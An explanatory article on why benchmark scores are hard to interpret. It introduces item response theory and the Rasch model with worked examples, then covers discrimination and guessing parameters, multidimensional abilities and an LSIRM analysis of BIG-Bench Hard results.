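# Why measuring intelligence with benchmarks is hard: item difficulty, the Rasch model and the dependence of difficulty on ability

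## What does it mean for a test question to be hard?

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that researchers use to estimate what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do in some domain, such as mathematics or programming. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a system. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that the scores also help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards. Every score depends on both the system's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. Nobody can observe either one directly, and in practice people infer each from the other. Educational testers have worked on the same problem with human examinees since the 1920s. Their work produced item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on a question from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties.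 Researchers now apply these models to AI.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, such as a multiple-choice question about chemistry or a reported bug to fix in a real software project. The system is the AI model or agent that takes the test, together with its tools and settings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, points out that in tasks with many steps the surrounding software contributes a good deal to the result through its search strategy, use of tools and recovery from errors. The score on such tasks therefore measures the model and its software together.

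The results fit into a table with one row per system and one column per item, whatever the tasks are. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 if the system solved the item and 0 if it did not. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a table of 134 systems by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and one of 48 by 12,257 for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The small table below uses data from *Best Test Design* (Wright and Stone, 1979), a handbook on testing people, and lists people from the highest total to the lowest. The arithmetic is the same for AI systems.

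| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Persons who solved it** | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |

### One percentage, two unknowns

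The usual summary of a row is the percentage correct, which depends on the items in the test. Person D solved items 1 to 3 but not items 4 and 5, and so scored 60%. D would have scored 100% on a test made of the first three items and 0% on a test made of the last two. Similarly, the percentage of people who solve an item depends on who takes the test. Half of the eight people solved item 3, but this was three of the four people from A to D and one of the four from E to H.

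The share of systems that solve a question depends on which systems are tested, and a system's score depends on which questions it is given, however long the test is. An item that 80% of one group of systems solve may be one that 90% of another group fail, and an unchanged system can score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another. *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (De Ayala, 2022) gives an example of each effect. In the first, two groups of 1,000 examinees take the same ten questions on mathematical reasoning. About 75% of the stronger group solve the first question, compared with about 8% of the weaker group, so the same question is easy for one group and hard for the other. In the second, a simulation, the same examinee gets 12 of 20 items right on an easy vocabulary test and 6 of 20 on a hard one.

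Knowing the average difficulty of a test is not enough to correct for this, as an example from Wright and Stone shows. They imagine one person taking five tests of eight items each, with expected scores of 0, 1, 5, 7 and 8. The tests with expected scores of 5 and 7 have the same average difficulty but differ in spread. In the test with an expected score of 7, the items are close together in difficulty and mostly below the person's level. In the other, the difficulties are spread widely enough that three items are too hard for the person.

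Some real leaderboards have the same issue, though it is harder to notice. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, grows over time. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that older systems were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on all 1,055, so two percentages in the same ranking can come from different sets of problems.

*autopsych*, a paper on a software tool for analysing tests, describes the traditional way to estimate a question's difficulty from how many students get it wrong, and a student's ability from what that student gets right. These estimates are circular, because the first depends on how able the students are and the second depends on how hard the questions are. If every system scores about 30% on a new benchmark, the systems may be weak or the questions may be hard. Stronger systems could get the same scores on correspondingly harder questions, so the average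 score can't distinguish the two cases.

Collecting more items of the same kind does not resolve the circularity either, although it reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes better statistics for benchmark results. *New Report*, a summary from NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the benchmark is only a sample from that universe. This distinction accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but it does not establish how hard the questions in that universe are.

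A question can also have a high failure rate because it is broken, and the proportion-correct standard would still count it as very hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a screening of nine benchmarks for items whose results did not fit with the rest of the test. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Some had wrong answer keys, and in others the grading program rejected "$7.00" because the expected answer was "7".

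### Floors and ceilings

Percentage scores also hide real differences between systems when a test is too easy or too hard for all of them. Scores cluster just under 100% when every system solves nearly every question (a ceiling effect) and just above 0% when hardly any system solves any (a floor effect).

Wright and Stone illustrate this with two people whose abilities lie a fixed distance apart. When a test has eight items whose difficulties all fall between the two abilities, the expected difference between their scores is eight points. When the test is too easy or too hard for both people, the expected difference is zero. It is also zero on a fourth test, which is centred correctly but has four items well below both people and four well above, because no item lies between them. A benchmark can therefore have an average score of 50% and be useless for comparing two particular systems.

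Ceiling effects are now common in AI benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds several leading systems above 90 on MMLU, an older test, and no MMLU score in the published results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The same paper warns that developers may drop a test because of cost or marketing, not only because scores are near the ceiling. The broadest count is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 text-based benchmarks. It compared the gap between the best and fifth-best systems on each benchmark with the noise expected in such scores, and rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the leaders were close to indistinguishable.

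The index measures how close the top systems' scores are to one another, so a high rating does not guarantee that those scores are near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie below the ceiling "stagnation". A tie at 97% suggests that the items have become too easy, while a tie at 40% may mean that today's systems share a limitation or that the benchmark is flawed.

A perfect score also shows that someone is above the test's range, but not how far above. They might still fail harder items. Wright and Stone conclude that there is no satisfactory way to settle on a finite measure of ability for someone who gets every item right or every item wrong. Measuring that person's ability requires a more suitable test.

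### Odds and logits

The same system may solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next, so it makes more sense to speak of its probability of success than to say that it either solves the item or does not. For people this probability is somewhat hypothetical, because nobody can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering it. But if an AI system keeps no memory between attempts, a tester can estimate the probability by repeating the item and counting the successes, as Stanford AIMS Lab observes.

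The models in the rest of this subject work with a rescaled version of probability. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

| Probability of success | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −3 |
| 12% | 0.14 | −2 |
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
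| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 3 |
| 98% | 55 | 4 |

Each step of one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.72. Near the middle of the range, one logit raises the probability by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%. Near the top, it raises it by about three, from 95% to 98%. The scale has no end in either direction, so 0% and 100% have no finite position on it, which is the same problem that arises with perfect scores.

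On De Ayala's ten questions, the weaker group trails the stronger by 29 to 69 percentage points, depending on the question. The gap is smallest on a question that 30% of the stronger group and 1% of the weaker group solve, because the weaker group could hardly score lower. After conversion to logits, all ten gaps lie between 3.4 and 3.9, so a single number describes the distance between the groups fairly well. Gaps on real benchmarks are seldom as consistent as in this textbook example. The conversion also doesn't correct for the choice of questions, since a score of 90% becomes 2.2 logits whether the test is easy or hard.

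### Ability as a latent quantity

In item response theory, ability is a latent quantity, which means that it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from its effects. It is the number a statistical model assigns to a system to predict which items the system will solve, and the evidence for it is a row of 1s and 0s for right and wrong answers. An item's difficulty is a position on the same scale.

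A single number per system may fail to account for which items the system solves, so this has to be checked against data. Wright and Stone compare two people who each get six of ten items right. One solves the six easiest, while the other solves the six hardest and fails the four easiest. No position on the scale explains the second record, although the total is the same. Actual tables often look more like the first case. Stanford AIMS Lab took the results of 50 systems on 100 items from a public leaderboard of language models and sorted the rows and columns by their totals. The correct answers were concentrated towards one corner of the table and became sparser towards the opposite one. Broadly, the stronger systems solved the items that the weaker ones solved, along with some others.

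An orderly table of this kind lets us call one system more able than another, or one item harder than another, within that set of items. Whether the items measure the intended ability is a separate question, which testers call validity. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark made of scraped problems. The scores may fit a single scale well, but the scale may measure how much each system has memorized. Ability on a benchmark therefore predicts success on items of a certain kind, but it does not define intelligence.

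### Where the problem came from

For most of the twentieth century, testers worked within classical test theory, which treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*. The true score is the average a person would get over many equivalent versions of the same test. The theory defines an item's difficulty as the proportion of examinees who answer it correctly, so a high "difficulty" marks an easy item. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, note that the theory's assumptions are easy to meet and that it has produced thousands of excellent tests. Its weakness is that true scores depend on the test and item difficulties depend on the sample of examinees. This does little harm as long as the sample resembles the people who will later take the test. That condition is hard to meet with AI, because the systems that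 take a benchmark next year are likely to be stronger than the ones its makers tried it on.

In 1925 Louis Thurstone tried to remove the dependence of an item's difficulty on the group tested. He converted the proportion of each age group that passed an item into a position on a bell curve, then linked the age groups through the items they shared. Wright and Stone object that the resulting scale still varied with the spread of ability in the sample. Frederic Lord argued in 1952 and 1953 that ability is more fundamental than any test score, because a person's true score drops on a harder test while their ability stays the same. He later wrote in *Item Response Theory* that the classical theory of items consists of "algebraic tautologies" about one group of examinees. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had faced the same problem in 1945, while standardizing an intelligence test for his country's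 Department of Defense. Wright and Stone quote him describing it as one of "defining the difficulty of an item independently of the population", and of defining a person's ability independently of the items that person solved. His solution, published in a 1960 book, was a model in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty.

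## How does the Rasch model separate difficulty from ability?

The Rasch model turns the difference between a system's ability and an item's difficulty into a chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system is as likely to solve it as to miss it. Dividing P by 1 − P gives a simpler formula for the odds:

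odds of success = exp(ability − difficulty)

The logarithm of the odds is just ability minus difficulty, so both numbers are in logits.

Take two systems, A with ability 0 and B with ability 1, and give them three items.

| Difficulty of the item | A's chance | B's chance | Gap in percentage points | A's odds | B's odds | B's odds ÷ A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 | 20.1 | 54.6 | 2.72 |
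| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 2.72 |

Measured in percentage points, B's lead is large on the middle item and almost disappears on the easy one. The ratio of the odds is the same every time, because the difficulty cancels:

exp(ability of B − difficulty) / exp(ability of A − difficulty) = exp(ability of B − ability of A)

If two systems have abilities of 1 and 0, the ratio of their odds of success on an item is exp(1), or about 2.72, whatever the item's difficulty. Likewise, the ratio of one system's odds on two items depends only on the items' difficulties, because the system's ability cancels out.

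In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966), Georg Rasch sets the odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability multiplied by the item's "easiness". A person with twice the ability of another therefore has twice the odds on every item. Taking logarithms turns this product into the subtraction above. Rasch admitted that splitting the odds into two factors might seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". He could not check it directly on human test-takers, and he defended it by its consequences.

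### When a system solves one of two items

The odds in the table are theoretical. A tester usually has only a 1 or a 0 for each system and item, so the model is useful only if the cancellation carries over to such records. It does if we also assume local independence, meaning that among systems of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. The chance that a system solves two items is then the product of its chances on each.

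Psychologists found this assumption startling, since people who do well on one question of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others. Rasch replied that differences in ability are enough to produce such correlations. Suppose half of a group of systems have ability −2, the other half have ability 2, and all try two items of difficulty 0. Half of the systems solve each item, so if the results were unrelated across the whole group, 25% would solve both. The model predicts about 40%, because the results are unrelated only within each half, where the stronger systems solve both items 78% of the time and the weaker ones 1%.

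Real tests can break the assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of several questions about the same passage, where a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

Now suppose that a system of ability *a* tries two items, with difficulties *d*₁ and *d*₂, and solves exactly one. Under local independence, the chances of the two possible outcomes are:

P(item 1 only) = exp(*a* − *d*₁) / [(1 + exp(*a* − *d*₁)) (1 + exp(*a* − *d*₂))]

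P(item 2 only) = exp(*a* − *d*₂) / [(1 + exp(*a* − *d*₁)) (1 + exp(*a* − *d*₂))]

The two denominators are identical, and both numerators contain the factor exp(*a*). When we divide the first chance by the sum of the two, all of that cancels:

P(item 1, given exactly one success) = 1 / (1 + exp(*d*₁ − *d*₂))

The ability *a* no longer appears. The next table shows this for an item of difficulty 0 and a harder one of difficulty 1.

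| Ability of the system | Solves only the easier item | Solves only the harder item | Share of single successes on the easier item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 73% |
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 73% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 73% |

A system of ability 0 solves exactly one of the two items half the time, while a system of ability −3 does so about 6% of the time. But when either system solves exactly one, that item is the easier one 73% of the time.

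This lets us compare two items by counting. In the table of eight people from Wright and Stone's handbook, persons A, D and E solved item 3 and missed item 4, while person C did the opposite. The count is three to one, so item 4 is estimated to be ln 3, or 1.1 logits, harder than item 3. Four people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why the method is less sensitive to who takes the test. If ten experts joined the group and solved both items, the share of people solving item 3 would rise from 50% to 78%, and the share solving item 4 from 25% to 67%. The count would still be three to one, because it excludes people who solve both items or neither.

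Rasch turned this into a check on the model. A researcher divides the people into groups by education, social status or even at random, and repeats the count in each group. If the model holds, the ratios differ between groups only by chance.

We can use the same algebra to compare two systems through the items that exactly one of them solved. Rasch thought this had little practical use, because a test for people usually has few items. AI benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro often have many items and are used to test few systems. Suppose one system solves 900 items that another misses, and the second solves 300 that the first misses. The estimated gap in ability is again ln 3, or 1.1 logits, and we can calculate it without knowing how hard any of the items are.

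Rasch came to see the importance of this cancellation through a 1959 conversation with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, which he recalls in *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977). He had earlier studied 125 former pupils who had received extra teaching in reading. Their schools had given them harder texts as they improved, so he needed a way to compare results from different texts. He used a model in which the expected number of reading errors is the product of a number for the reader and a number for the text. He told Frisch about the version for reading speed. If a pupil has read 100 words in total from two equally difficult texts, the chance that 55 of them came from the first text is the chance of 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, however fast the pupil reads. Frisch noticed that the number for the reader had vanished from the formula. It "was eliminated, that is most interesting!",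 he said repeatedly. A few days later Rasch realized what had struck Frisch, and began to look for the whole class of models with this property.

### Why the number of correct answers is enough

With more than two items, the same cancellation determines how much a total score can tell us. Suppose that a system tries a whole test and solves *r* of the items. The probability of its exact pattern of successes and failures is

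exp(*r* × ability − sum of the difficulties of the solved items) / *D*

where *D* is the same for every pattern. All patterns with the same total share the factor exp(*r* × ability). If we already know the total, this factor cancels, and the probability of each pattern depends only on the difficulties.

If a system solves only one of three items, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, the Rasch model gives a 67% probability that it solved the easiest, 24% that it solved the middle one and 9% that it solved the hardest. These probabilities are the same for weak and strong systems, so once we know that a system solved only one item, we learn nothing more about its ability from knowing which one.

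Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic, a concept that the British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922. Rasch had studied with Fisher in London in the 1930s and considered the idea very important. In *The origin of the Rasch model*, Wright quotes Rasch as saying that "'sufficient' stands for 'exhaustive'".

In the table of eight people, the Rasch model gives persons A and B the same ability because both solved four items. A missed item 4, while B missed item 5, which is harder. A's failure on the easier item exactly offsets A's success on the harder one. Which items each person missed is still useful for checking whether the model fits.

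Stanford AIMS Lab starts from the average score and argues back to the Rasch model. Reporting only a system's average accuracy discards which items it solved. This loses no information about ability only if the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability. Among models in which success rises with the difference between ability and difficulty, only the Rasch model meets this condition. If some items separated strong from weak systems more sharply than others, the answers to those items would need more weight. The lab concludes that developers should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average score. This applies only when the average is meant to measure ability, because reporting how many items a system solved requires no model.

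### Breaking the circle

Estimating an item's difficulty requires knowing the test-takers' abilities, which in turn have to be estimated using the items' difficulties. The Rasch model avoids this circularity by replacing each person's unknown ability with their total score, which is observed.

For AI systems, we would take each system's total score as given. The probability of its particular pattern of right and wrong answers then depends only on the item difficulties, as in the example with three items. We would multiply these probabilities across all the systems and choose the difficulties that make the observed table as likely as possible. The calculation never uses the systems' abilities, and it doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve or any other distribution.

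A system that solves every item, or none, contributes nothing to this calibration. Only one pattern of answers can produce such a total, so given that total, the pattern has probability 1 whatever the item difficulties are. If the leading systems all get perfect scores on a benchmark, their results can't show which items are harder, and that information has to come from weaker systems.

Once the difficulties are fixed, each system's ability can be estimated from its total number of successes. The standard estimate is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. This allows comparisons between systems that took different tests, as long as both tests' item difficulties are on the same scale. In the following made-up example, each test has 30 items, ten at each of three difficulties.

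| System | Difficulties of the items | Items solved | Percentage correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2, −1 and 0 | 20 of 30 | 67% | −0.2 |
| Y | 1, 2 and 3 | 10 of 30 | 33% | 1.2 |

Y has half of X's score but is 1.4 logits more able. On any item, Y's odds of success are about four times X's. With 30 items, each ability estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 logits, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

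Rasch needed this kind of comparison for his pupils, who had read different texts in different years. It would also be useful to AI developers who replace a benchmark when it becomes too easy. But X and Y can be compared only if both sets of items have already been calibrated on one scale.

### The zero is arbitrary

The data determine the differences between abilities and difficulties, but not the numbers themselves. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, all the differences stay the same, and so does every prediction. Briggs, in *The Rasch Model Paradigm*, a set of course notes, gives three pairs of values that no data could tell apart:

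| Ability | Difficulty | Ability − difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 82% |

Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero point. Rasch picks one item as a standard and measures the rest against it. With the standard item at 0, a system's ability is the logit of its chance of solving that item. According to Briggs, users of the Rasch model usually set the average difficulty of the items to zero, while those in a rival tradition set the average ability of the people to zero. In the second case, adding a few strong systems to the group lowers the ability values of the systems already in it, although none of them has become worse.

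An ability of 0 therefore does not mean no ability, just as 0 °C does not mean no heat. A system with ability 2 has odds of success on each item 2.72 times as high as a system with ability 1, but it is not twice as able. For the same reason, an ability of 1.2 from one calibration cannot be compared with an ability of 0.8 from another until the two scales are linked.

### Contest ratings have the same form

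Chess players have long used a similar scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, each competitor has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of B − strength of A)))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of the item. If exactly one of two systems solves an item, the Rasch model also gives the same formula for the chance that it was B, with abilities as the strengths. We can therefore treat each such item as a match between the two systems, won by the one that solved it.

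The Elo system is a version of the Bradley–Terry model that updates ratings after every game. Each 400-point increase in a player's lead over an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one logit is about 174 Elo points. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64. After the game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, the favourite gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

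Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI systems' answers, has ranked systems with Elo ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that these ratings share the strengths and limits of the Rasch scale. If the model holds, the difference between two ratings does not depend on which opponents the systems faced. The zero point is arbitrary, so a system rated 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no single number per system can describe the results.

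Late in life, Rasch noticed that his theory of objects meeting test conditions also covers objects that meet each other. He called this a very recent discovery in *Georg Rasch Reviews "Probabilistic Models"* (1978), a letter about his 1960 book.

### Specific objectivity

Rasch called the property behind all these results specific objectivity. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) wanted a comparison of two people not to depend on which items the tester used or who else took the test. Likewise, a comparison of two items should not depend on which people answered them or which other items were in the test. He called such comparisons "specifically objective" in the 1966 paper. The term does not come from the 1960 book, which he later described as a first step towards the idea.

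*On Specific Objectivity* gives the fullest definition, which starts from a frame of reference made up of objects, agents that act on them, and the possible outcomes. In testing, these are the test-takers, the items and the right or wrong answers. Rasch illustrates this by dropping two ashtrays from six heights. The heavy one survives the four lowest drops and the light one only the two lowest.

| | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 | Height 5 | Height 6 |
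|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ashtray | survives | survives | survives | survives | breaks | breaks |
| Light ashtray | survives | survives | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |

The statement "the heavy ashtray is more solid" matches the results at heights 3 and 4, but the two ashtrays do equally well at the other four heights. Rasch calls such a comparison local because its result changes with the height. The weaker statement "the heavy ashtray is at least as solid" matches the results at all six heights, so this comparison is global. Comparisons of the objects are specifically objective if every pair of objects in the frame can be compared globally.

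For systems A and B from the start of this section, the gap in percentage points is a local comparison because it is 3, 23 or 7 depending on the item, while the ratio of their odds is global because it is the same for every item. In his 1966 paper, Rasch reports a proof that, for answers that are either right or wrong, this kind of objectivity is possible only if the data follow his model, apart from minor mathematical exceptions.

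Rasch writes that specific objectivity is "not an absolute concept", because it holds only within the stated frame. Difficulties calibrated on one class of systems, such as chatbots answering school mathematics questions, do not depend on which chatbots from that class took the test. The algebra does not extend this to a new kind of system or question, so someone has to test whether the model still fits.

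Rasch's followers have sometimes made this claim more strongly. Wright and Stone compare a good test to a yardstick, noting that nobody asks to see the yardstick when a man says he is five feet eleven. They concede that real tests can only approximate this. They also quote the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who wrote in 1965 that when the model fits, its results do not depend on the sample of people or items "within some broad limits".

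### Everything depends on the fit

Every result in this section depends on that condition. If the odds ratio between two systems is 3 on one set of items and 0.5 on another, no single difference in ability can describe both results, but the formula will still produce a number. A tester can check whether the model fits without knowing any ability or difficulty. Rasch shows that, if the model holds, all tables of 1s and 0s with the same row and column totals are equally likely. A table is evidence against the model if it looks very unusual among them, for example because one group of people does far better on one group of items.

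Rasch had mixed results when he applied the model to intelligence tests. Raven's matrices, the first he tried, fitted the model almost perfectly. A Danish military test did not, and he told the head of the military psychologists that it seemed to mix several kinds of subject matter. Wright recounts that the psychologist Børge Prien was then given six months to produce a replacement with four separate parts, each containing items of a single kind.

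Two of the four new parts, on number sequences and letter patterns, fitted the model well. The other two, on geometric figures and verbal analogies, did not fit, although Prien had built them just as carefully. Rasch eventually traced the failure to the time limits. Those two parts had been too easy in trials with 200 people, and under pressure to finish, he and the test's constructor had cut the time allowed until the scores fell. As a result, the tests measured a mixture of ability and speed. When he later grouped the people by how many items they had attempted, the model fitted within each group and the relative difficulties of the items were the same for slow and fast workers, so the items themselves were suitable. A tight limit on steps or running time could distort the results of a test of AI agents in the same way.

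## Can a question be harder for one system and easier for another?

In the Rasch model, an item that is harder than another for one system is harder for every system. The chance of solving an item, plotted against ability, follows the same S-shaped curve for every item, and difficulty only moves the curve left or right, so the curves never cross. Real items often don't fit this pattern. Some separate weak systems from strong ones more sharply than others, some can be answered correctly by guessing, and some need a skill that the rest of the test does not.

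### Discrimination

The two-parameter model lets the curves differ in steepness:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

An item's discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Its difficulty is still the ability at which the chance of success is one half. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the formula is the Rasch model.

Suppose item A has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, and item B has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.6.

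| Ability of the system | Chance on item A | Chance on item B | Harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 21% | A |
| −1 | 12% | 31% | A |
| −0.2 | 40% | 40% | neither |
| 1 | 88% | 55% | B |
| 2 | 98% | 67% | B |

The curves cross at an ability of −0.2, so which item is harder depends on the system's ability. B has the higher difficulty value only because the model defines difficulty as the ability needed for a 50% chance of success. If the standard were a 20% chance, A would be the harder item, because a system needs an ability of −0.7 to reach it on A and only −2.2 on B.

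When two items' curves cross, Rasch's counting method also stops giving comparisons that are independent of the test-takers. Among systems of ability −1, about 3.3 solve only B for each one that solves only A, so a Rasch calibration would rate A 1.2 logits harder than B. Among systems of ability 2, about 27 solve only A for each one that solves only B, so the calibration would rate B 3.3 logits harder than A. Andrich (1998) warns in *Some Insights into Objective Measurement* that the order of difficulty can depend on who takes the test when discriminations differ.

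The systems stay in the same order, because a more able system still has the better chance on every item. But the items no longer share a common unit of ability, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. If two systems have abilities of 1 and 0, the stronger one's odds are 7.4 times the weaker one's on item A but only 1.6 times on item B. The number of correct answers is also no longer enough to estimate ability, since a success on A counts four times as much as a success on B. On a test of just these two items, a system that solves only A gets an estimated ability of 0.9 and one that solves only B gets −0.8, whereas the Rasch model would give both the same estimate.

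### Guessing

A system that knows nothing about a multiple-choice question with four options still has about a 25% chance of getting it right. The three-parameter model adds a floor of this kind to each item's curve:

P = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a guessing value of 0.25, a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success instead of 50%.

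Guessing can make curves cross even when all discriminations are equal. Take an open-ended question of difficulty 0 and a four-option question of difficulty 1, both with a discrimination of 1. The four-option question is easier for a system of ability −3, which has a 26% chance of answering it correctly and a 5% chance on the open-ended question. It is harder for a system of ability 2, which has an 80% chance on it and an 88% chance on the open-ended question.

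The guessing value may not show whether anyone guessed. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) considers two researchers who analyse the same test with different versions of the model and disagree about whether the students guess. Different parameter values can imply the same probabilities of right and wrong answers, and when they do, no amount of data can show which researcher is right.

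Adding parameters to the model does not reliably improve its predictions for AI systems. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compares versions with one to four parameters per item. A four-parameter version gave the best result overall, but the simpler versions sometimes did better with traditional estimation methods.

### Several abilities

The models so far give each system a single ability, so they cannot describe a system that is strong in mathematics and weak in code. A multidimensional model gives each system one ability per skill and each item one discrimination per skill. For two skills, the general formula in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) becomes:

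log-odds of success = (maths discrimination × maths ability) + (code discrimination × code ability) − difficulty

Suppose system M has a maths ability of 2 and a code ability of −1, and system C has the reverse. All three items below have a difficulty of 0.

| Item | Maths discrimination | Code discrimination | M's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure maths | 1 | 0 | 88% | 27% |
| Pure code | 0 | 1 | 27% | 88% |
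| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |

The code item is harder for M and the maths item is harder for C. We can't say which system is more able, because the ranking depends on the mix of items. On a test with 20 pure items of each kind, both have an expected score of 57%. With 30 maths items and 10 code items, M's expected score is 73% and C's is 42%. With 10 maths items and 30 code items, C would have the higher expected score.

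*The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit* (Goldstein and Blinkhorn, 1982) raises this problem for school mathematics tests that mix algebra and geometry. It argues that a total score always weights one subject against the other, if only through the number of questions on each. If most of the questions are on algebra, the geometry items will not fit the Rasch model, and vice versa, so an item may fit poorly only because it is in the minority.

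### Two systems with nearly the same score

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in the answers of 1,348 AI systems to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of reasoning tasks. The data come from a public leaderboard of open-weight systems, so they do not cover today's leading commercial ones. Among other pairs, the researchers compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with a variant of Phi-3-mini. The two systems' total numbers of correct answers differ by 14.

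| Task | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Object counting | 39.2% | 61.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| All 5,761 items | 56.5% | 56.2% |

Exactly one of the two systems was right on 2,158 items, Phi on 1,086 of them and DeepSeek on 1,072. For two equally able systems, the Rasch model predicts an even split both overall and within every task. The overall split is nearly even, but the splits within some tasks are not. Phi's odds of success are nine times DeepSeek's on adjective order, while DeepSeek's odds are about 4.5 times Phi's on geometric shapes. Each task has about 250 items, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Geometric shapes are much harder than adjective order for Phi, but the two tasks are about equally hard for DeepSeek.

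Other differences have less to do with skill. Web of Lies, a BBH task, has 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". The system BgGPT solved every "Yes" item and none of the "No" items, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each set of items was easy for one system and impossible for the other, but a system that always answered "Yes" and another that always answered "No" would produce the same results without reasoning about any item.

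To study such patterns across all the systems, Luo and colleagues added a term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − distance between system and item

The distance is measured on a two-dimensional map. The statistical procedure places systems close to the items they solve more often than their ability and the items' difficulty would suggest. On the fitted map, items from the same task often clustered by correct answer. The researchers measured this clustering on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means that all of an item's nearest neighbours share its answer. It was 0.96 for yes-or-no items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

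The scoring method contributes to this clustering. In a separate experiment with up to 18 systems and items from four benchmarks, the researchers kept the prompts the same but changed which text they scored. Items clustered more strongly by correct answer when the researchers compared the probabilities a system gave to the labels A, B, C and D than when they compared the probabilities it gave to the full answers.

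But answering habits do not explain everything. In a test on 100 systems, the researchers first allowed for each system doing better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved predictions of held-back answers in all ten trials. The average log loss, a penalty for putting a low probability on what actually happened, fell from 0.354 to 0.332. The gain is modest and applies to the same systems and items that the researchers used to fit the model.

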